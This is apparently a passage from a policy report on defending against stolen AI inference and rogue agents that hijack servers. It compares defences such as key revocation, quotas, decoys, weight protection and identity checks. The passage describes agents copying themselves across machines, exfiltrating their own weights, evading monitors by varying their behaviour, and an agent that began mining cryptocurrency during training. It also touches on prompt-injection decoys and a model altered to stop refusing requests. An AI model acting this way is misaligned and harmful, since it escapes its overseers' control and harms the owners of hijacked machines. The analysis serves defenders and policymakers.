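| Wallet bans at pools | Weakened | Absent | Absent | Absent | Only miners use pools, and they can switch |
| Deliberately triggered pool bans | Weakened | Absent | Absent | Absent | The effect lasts only while defenders repeat it |
| Proof-of-work changes | Weakened | Absent | Absent | Absent | They break only mining programs |
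| Falling income from coins | Weakened | Absent | Absent | Absent | Victims pay for the electricity |
| Exchange identity checks | Weakened | Weakened | Absent | Absent | They affect only people with coins to sell |
| Delisting of privacy coins | Weakened | Weakened | Absent | Absent | Swap services still accept the coins |
| Ledger tracing | Weakened | Weakened | Absent | Absent | It works on Bitcoin but rarely on Monero |
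| Mining-traffic alerts | Working | Absent | Absent | Absent | Inference involves no pool |
| Patching and closing servers | Working | Weakened | Weakened | Working | A thief with a leaked key needs no open server |
| Revoking credentials | Weakened | Working | Weakened | Weakened | It doesn't stop a model on a hijacked machine |
| Quotas and spending alerts | Weakened | Working | Weakened | Weakened | Some machines cost the same however busy they are |
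| Processor and GPU monitoring | Working | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Inference looks normal where AI work is normal |
| Abuse detection by AI companies | Absent | Weakened | Weakened | Absent | They see only requests to their own models |
| Protection of model weights | Absent | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Anyone can download published weights |
| Removal from hijacked machines | Working | Working | Working | Weakened | An agent may have copies elsewhere |
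| Decoy servers | Weakened | Working | Working | Weakened | An agent with its own model sends nobody its instructions |
| Identity checks at cloud providers | Weakened | Weakened | Absent | Absent | They apply only when someone opens an account |

### How much direct use takes away

The first eight defences in the table disappear under direct use, but most of them achieved little against miners. The wallets that minexmr banned had earned about 1% of Freebuf's coins, and Akamai's false logins worked only while Akamai kept sending them. Changes to Monero's proof of work probably ended some campaigns, but the developers stopped making them. Huang and colleagues, who traced Bitcoin botnets' payments, reported no arrests. Exchange checks linked Armbrust's coins to his name but didn't stop Parks from spending the coins he had mined. Thieves kept building Monero botnets after Binance dropped the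 coin.

Competition from specialised chips did more damage to Bitcoin botnets than any of these defences. The nearest equivalent for stolen inference is a fall in the price of legal access, which makes theft less worthwhile. But the attacker Sysdig observed was probably saving only a few dollars, so a lower price might not have deterred him.

Losing mining-traffic alerts is more serious, because they led ROME's developers to the training episodes in which the agent had started mining. Researchers also lose a way to measure the problem. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could total what malware had mined only because pools published their payments, and a thief who uses a model directly receives no such payments. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who studied ways of detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, write that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the scale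 of the threat.

### At the machine itself

Patching software faults would not have protected the server in Sysdig's case. Clark reports that the attacker exploited no fault, because the server answered requests from anyone. He advises organisations to close such servers to outsiders, to put a firewall and a password check in front of any that remote users need, and to search their own network addresses for open ones, as an attacker would.

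These steps reliably protect a server if its owner takes them, but SentinelLABS repeatedly saw the same servers, which shows that many owners don't. Defenders could concentrate on the roughly 5,000 servers that were both highly capable and usually reachable. To warn the owners, they would still have to identify them, which is hard when a server uses a home internet connection.

Securing exposed servers also slows an agent's spread, because each copy captures fewer new machines. Removing intruders shortens the time the agent holds each machine. If owners found and removed intruders twice as fast, the minimum capture rate the agent needs to keep growing would double. Without measurements of real agents, nobody can say how much faster owners would need to act to stop that growth.

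Monitoring can reveal an intruder on a machine that normally does little. According to Clark, the owner of an exposed server would see higher processor use and an open port, but not the attack the model was helping to plan. High load is normal on a busy AI server, so the owner needs a baseline. One method is to add up the GPU time that approved jobs should have used and investigate any excess. This works best where a scheduling program assigns every job and records who requested it.

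Defenders have to remove the intruder's ways back in, such as the extra login that METR's attacker created, as well as the program he left running. An agent with copies on several machines would be harder to remove, because a copy that defenders missed could break in again.

### Keys, quotas and bills

Revoking a stolen key cuts off access almost immediately, but someone first has to notice the theft. METR's attacker kept using one key for three weeks, partly because heavy use was normal there.

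A quota caps how much of a service one account can use, so it limits the loss before anyone notices. Whoever misused the Mexican developers' Gemini key ran up about $1,700 an hour, so a hard limit of $1,800, ten times their normal bill, would have stopped the theft in about an hour if the billing system had recorded use immediately. Billing systems can take hours to do so, and a six-hour delay at the same rate would cost about $10,000.

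Customers have a reason to avoid hard limits, which would shut down their own product if legitimate demand rose suddenly. Quotas also depend on the people who can raise them, and Parks had invented a training company to explain why he needed so many machines.

Spending limits and alerts don't help when an intruder uses a machine that costs the same whether it is busy or idle. A company that rents a GPU server by the month pays the same even if an intruder runs a model on it every night. Spending alerts would catch an agent only if it tried to add more machines to the company's account.

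### What AI companies can detect

When a thief uses a stolen key, the AI company processes every request and can look for signs of abuse. In September 2025, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Anthropic detected a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic found an operation that no single victim could have seen in full, but only after the group had begun attacking its targets.

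Attackers can make this harder by dividing their work among models from different companies. In February 2026 researchers discovered that someone had broken into Mexican government and water utility systems using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Each company could see only the requests sent to its own model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues have proposed a standard format for alerts about agents and an international exchange where AI companies and cloud providers would pool those alerts, but neither is in use yet.

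Research shows that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances of success. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading models could complete a simulated 32-step break-in on a small, weakly defended network. As a rough illustration, suppose a defender has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each step, independently of the others. The intruder then gets through all 32 steps unnoticed about 19% of the time. If the defender's chance rises to 10% per step, that falls to about 3%.

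But an agent can attack many networks at once. With thirty targets and a 3.4% chance at each, it would have about a 65% chance of getting into at least one. Shared alerts could reduce that chance, because the first organisation to notice the agent could tell the others what to look for. They would help less if the agent behaved differently at each target, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect advanced agents to do.

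AI companies can no longer see what a thief is doing once he switches to a model with published weights, as the operator in Sysdig's case apparently did. If a company bans him, he may lose access to its best model but still be able to continue his work.

Protecting weights matters only for models that developers keep private. If an agent copied a private model to a hijacked machine, the model's developer could no longer read the requests sent to that copy or switch it off. Developers can make copying harder by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Copying the 500 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model would take a little over an hour at one gigabit per second, but 46 days at one megabit per second.

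None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 tested such a limit against an agent trying to steal its own weights. An agent could also avoid the limit by leaving behind an open-weight successor, as the Claude and GPT models did in the self-replication tests.

### Decoys for thieves and agents

A decoy can pose as a free AI model or as a computer worth breaking into. Symantec and Pillar have used the first kind to learn how people steal inference, but neither company's decoy stopped the thieves from using other people's servers.

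Records from a decoy can help other defenders recognise the same tool. The tool in Sysdig's case printed one fixed marker before the output of a test command and another after it. Clark considers this a strong sign of automation, since a person reading the screen would not need markers. The developer could quickly change the markers' wording, but the surrounding program would still need some way to find the output. An agent that wrote new code for each target might leave no such pattern.

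Some researchers hope that a decoy could also mislead an agent through prompt injection, for instance with a web page containing text that the model mistakes for new instructions. Developers of attack tools have anticipated this. Clark found that the tool instructed its model to treat anything it collected from a target as data and never as instructions. Models don't always follow such warnings, so prompt injection might still work, but it is less dependable than recording what the agent does.

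An agent that already runs its own model does not need to send its instructions to a decoy model. Defenders could instead offer it a decoy machine to take over. The machine would probably need an expensive real GPU, or a very convincing imitation, to attract an agent looking for inference. If the agent copied itself there, defenders would get its weights and instructions, and perhaps the addresses of other copies. They would also have to keep it from attacking others from the decoy, but if it found its outgoing connections blocked, it might leave before revealing much.

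Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend public funding for research on decoys designed for agents, and ask organisations that already run ordinary decoys to start collecting data on agents' behaviour. They say the understanding of how to detect such agents is "deeply underdeveloped". The decoys that caught human thieves in 2026 are therefore only limited evidence of how well decoys would work against an agent acting alone.

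### Identity checks on people who rent computers

Identity checks at a cloud provider apply only when someone opens an account or pays for computing. The United States has considered making them compulsory for foreign customers since January 2021, when a presidential order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules. The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal in January 2024 and accepted comments until 29 April. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that businesses in other industries already do similar checks.

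The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require providers to verify a foreign customer's identity before opening an account. They would have to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet, and record the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. They would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The rule would also cover free trials.

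AGORA lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, and the department doesn't appear to have finalised it since. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* that the department introduce the identity checks first and work out the separate requirements for AI models later. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures would be ineffective, put customers' privacy at risk and make American cloud companies less competitive.

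The known cases partly support the doubts about effectiveness. Parks was American, and the rule exempts US customers once the provider has established that they are American. Ho would have counted as foreign, but he allegedly used the identities of people in California and Texas, so a provider would have had to detect a false claim to be American. Armbrust used his former employer's account. The METR attacker and the operators of the two attack tools didn't need cloud accounts to get inference.

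Identity checks could still hinder an agent that mines cryptocurrency on ordinary hijacked servers to pay for a GPU, though it could try a stolen identity or look for a company with weaker checks.

Newer US measures mostly aim to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they can't legally buy. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires companies that receive certain licensed chips in China to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a further restriction that the bureau introduced in November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries.

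The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, counts for about 15,800 units, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 760 of them. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers have to ask about a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule would not affect a thief who needs one GPU, and the owner of a hijacked server has no new customer to check.

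WilmerHale also questions whether the bureau has the legal authority to regulate rented computing in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that the House of Representatives had passed a bill on the subject, the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill had been in the Senate for over ten months.

### Recognising what a computer is doing

A cloud provider that could recognise the kind of work a machine was doing might notice theft without knowing who the customer was. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examine a related problem, in which AI developers split a large training run into smaller jobs to avoid rules that apply above a certain size. They write that providers already record what hardware a customer rents and for how long, network traffic, energy use and, in some cases, how busy each GPU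 is. Providers don't collect the customer's code or data, which would violate privacy.

The method compares each job with three thresholds: the total number of calculations, the number per second and the speed at which machines exchange data. A job that reaches all three counts as training, a job that reaches one or two needs inspection, and anything else is not training. The suggested threshold for total calculations is 10²⁴. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ a second, so a thief running a model on one GPU would need more than 30 years to reach it. The method would correctly classify his job as not training, so it wouldn't help the machine's owner detect the theft.

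One of Seferis and Fist's arguments does apply to stolen inference. A developer can disguise a training run by adding other activity, but can't reduce the calculations the run needs. Similarly, a thief can't hide inference by making the machine do less than the model requires. However, Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, whereas an agent may be able to work slowly indefinitely and stay below a limit on speed.

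The paper makes a logical case for workload classification but includes no tests on real workloads. It notes that existing public datasets don't represent the largest training runs. Even a perfect classifier would recognise only the type of work, not whether the owner had allowed it. A provider could combine the result with the account's history. If a customer had only ever hosted a website, the provider could warn them that a language model was running on their server, but the same result would be normal for an AI company.

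### Who knows, and who has a reason to act

Whether a cloud provider acts on what it knows depends partly on who bears the loss. When a thief opens his own account and doesn't pay, as Parks did, the provider has the records and bears the loss. Even then, Parks kept his scheme going for months.

If the thief uses somebody else's account, the provider still has the best information, because it can compare each hour's use with the customer's past use. But it can bill the customer, who may learn about the theft only when the bill arrives. METR was using free credits, so it didn't have a bill to warn it.

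US law limits credit card holders' liability for unauthorised charges to $50, so card companies have good reason to look for unusual spending and block it. A similar limit on cloud bills would give providers a stronger reason to detect stolen keys and set sensible default quotas. It could also make customers more careless with their keys, and some might falsely claim theft to avoid paying for their own use. Providers can't easily tell theft from a customer's own use when the requests carry a valid key.

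The owner of a hijacked server may never receive a surprising bill. If he owns the hardware, he pays only for extra electricity, and he won't think to check a server he has forgotten about. Outsiders often know more than he does. Companies that scan the internet can see that his model server is open, and a victim of an attack launched from it can see its address, but neither can close it. His internet provider could warn him or block outside requests, but it would have to deal with annoyed customers while the benefit went mostly to strangers.

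Lawmakers have begun to address some of these incentives. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce. That could help a company that already wants to report a suspicious customer, but it wouldn't require anyone to look for theft.

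Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed liability instead. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, their AI Agent Accountability Act would make people liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would also be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An owner who didn't know that an agent was using his server wouldn't be running it knowingly. If the agent also had no human operator, only its developer could be held responsible. Even the developer's responsibility might be unclear for a model like the one requested by the tool in Sysdig's case, which someone had altered to stop it refusing requests.
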